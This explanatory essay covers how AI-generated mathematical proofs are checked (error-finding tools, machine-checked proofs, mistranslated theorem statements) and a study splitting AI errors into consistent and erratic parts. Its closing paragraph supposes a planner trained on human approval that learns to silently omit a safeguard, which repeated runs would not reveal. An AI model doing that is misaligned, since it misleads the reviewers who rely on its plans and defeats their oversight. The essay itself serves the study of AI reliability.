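Some mistakes in published mathematics leave the theorem intact, rather like slack moves in a won game. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI checking tool called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven mathematics preprints released by OpenAI. OpenAI's own review had missed the mistakes, and experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions survived revision. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 assessments of the proofs of ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. They found no confirmed, substantive error remaining in any of the main results, though they did not reconstruct all ten proofs themselves.

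Other mistakes do change it. The same *Notes* describe a manuscript that GPT-6 Pro drafted and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, reviewed. OSVerify found a major error, which GPT-6 Pro repaired. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong before OSVerify found another error that broke the proof. Those three reviews may have provided little more evidence than one, because the reviewers came from the same company as GPT-6 Pro and could well miss the same errors.

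Researchers have measured the number of such errors much better than the time experts take to find them. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a set of open language models, observes that models rarely make surface mistakes, so a paper can read well and still contain a fundamental error that takes an expert a long time to find. This observation does not come from a timing study, but it agrees with the referees' reports and with the reviews that found nothing. It also fits the late Go endgames, where KataGo's losing moves looked reasonable.

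An experiment that properly timed how long experts take to find errors would have to use mistakes that models had actually made. *K2-Horizon* points out that inserting mistakes into good papers can produce odd ones that wouldn't arise in practice. Reviewers might find those faster or slower than real errors.

### What computer checking changes

Computer-checked proofs have to spell out even the steps that mathematicians usually skip as standard. AI has made these proofs much quicker to produce. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, reports that Fable 5.2 built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2.

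The checking program plays much the same role as a tablebase in chess. An error in the argument can't hide behind good writing.

People still have to make sure that the computer is checking the right theorem. If someone translated Fermat's Last Theorem so that it covered at least one exponent above 2 instead of all of them, the program would accept a proof for n = 4, which Fermat himself had.

Translation errors are common. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems from a leading journal that people had translated by hand and reviewed. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations that the reviewers had missed. In another seven papers, the audits found that the published theorem was false because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. A larger collection of 3,604 translated statements had needed 511 corrections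 by October 2026.

AI systems also prove the wrong theorem. *ProofCouncil* (2026) tested an AI agent on 33 research problems, and two of its responses were correct solutions to easier versions of the problem. Checking every step of those solutions would not have exposed the mistake, but comparing the answer with the question did. The main benefit of computer checking for human reviewers is that they can concentrate on the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, they would otherwise have had to read 17 million lines.

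People can also check an AI's proof by understanding it well enough to improve it. An internal Anthropic model found a proof that refuted two long-standing assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. Two computer scientists simplified and strengthened the proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026).

One of the problems, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For a list of n numbers, the number of steps in the standard method grows roughly as n². Many researchers had assumed that no method could lower the exponent, but the new one lowers it to 1.9992. For a billion numbers, that would save less than 2% of the steps even if everything else were equal, so the result matters for theory but hardly at all in practice. The exponent for the other problem, finding the shortest routes between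 all pairs of points in a network, fell from 3 to 2.9995.

Someone who can shorten an argument and derive more from it almost certainly understands why it works. This is stronger evidence that the argument is correct than a referee's failure to find a mistake. Reviewers of a real-world plan could try to simplify and extend its reasoning in the same way, though a simpler, coherent argument wouldn't prove that the plan will work.

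### Consistent errors and erratic ones

A reviewer can sometimes catch a mistake by asking the AI to do the task again, but this doesn't work if the AI repeats the mistake.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, measured this by giving models the same task at least 30 times. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

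The bias is the consistent part of the error, or how far the model's average answer is from the right one. The variance is the erratic part, or how much the answers differ from each other. For programming tasks, both were calculated from which automatic tests the model's code passed. If the code passes a given test in a fraction p of runs, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p).

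| Runs that pass the test | Error | Consistent part | Erratic part | Erratic share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 15 of 30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 27 of 30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The study focuses on the last column. A high share means that a model's mistakes rarely recur, not that it makes many random mistakes. The model in the bottom row is nearly always right.

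The erratic share of errors rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Longer tasks tend to be harder, but difficulty wasn't the whole explanation, because when Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, the longer ones were still more erratic, although about as accurate. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors were about as erratic as those of smaller models or more so, though this trend was noisy. The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family, all well behind the best systems of late 2026.

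The best-known engine errors are consistent. KataGo misjudged loops of stones so reliably that Pelrine could beat it repeatedly. But the methods that found these errors favoured consistent ones, because an adversary learns from mistakes it can provoke reliably, and a person can only copy an attack that works repeatedly. Engines also make erratic errors, which these methods would tend to miss. In one of Husna and Müller's endgames, KataGo switched between winning and losing moves partly by luck.

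The link between long reasoning and erratic errors has no clear equivalent in games, because the user usually decides how many visits an engine gets. The setting that limits how much a language model can reason is more comparable to an engine's visit count. Raising this limit improved the models' results and made most of them slightly less erratic, which is consistent with the effect of extra search on engines in most positions.

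Averaging several answers also helped. In a test with one of the OpenAI models, it shrank the erratic part of the error in proportion to the number of answers averaged, but left the consistent part unchanged. So if a reviewer runs a planner five times, disagreement among the plans is a useful warning, but five identical plans are only weak evidence that the plan is good. Hägele and colleagues also point out that repetition is often impractical once an AI is acting in the world, because its actions may be irreversible.

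Current models repeat some errors very consistently. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models problems from a graduate economics exam on five occasions. On the ordinary versions without explanations, the models were right 55% of the time, but their consistency score was 0.86, where 1 means the same answer every time. When a misleading detail was added to the question, accuracy fell to 44% and the consistency score barely changed, at 0.87.

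Asking the models to explain the ordinary problems raised their accuracy to 62%. The explanations were coherent in 86% of cases, but the reasoning was correct in only 58%, so a reader judging by coherence would have accepted many bad ones. Many of the 38 models were fairly weak, and the best got 83% of the ordinary problems right. The results don't contradict Hägele and colleagues, who found that errors were least erratic on questions that needed little reasoning.

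Hägele and colleagues think that failures on long, complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for models whose training objective differs from what people want. They worry that the consistent part of the error will come to dominate as these models improve, though their own tasks had clear right answers. Training a planner on human approval is one such case. If the planner learned to leave out a safeguard, running it again wouldn't reveal the omission.
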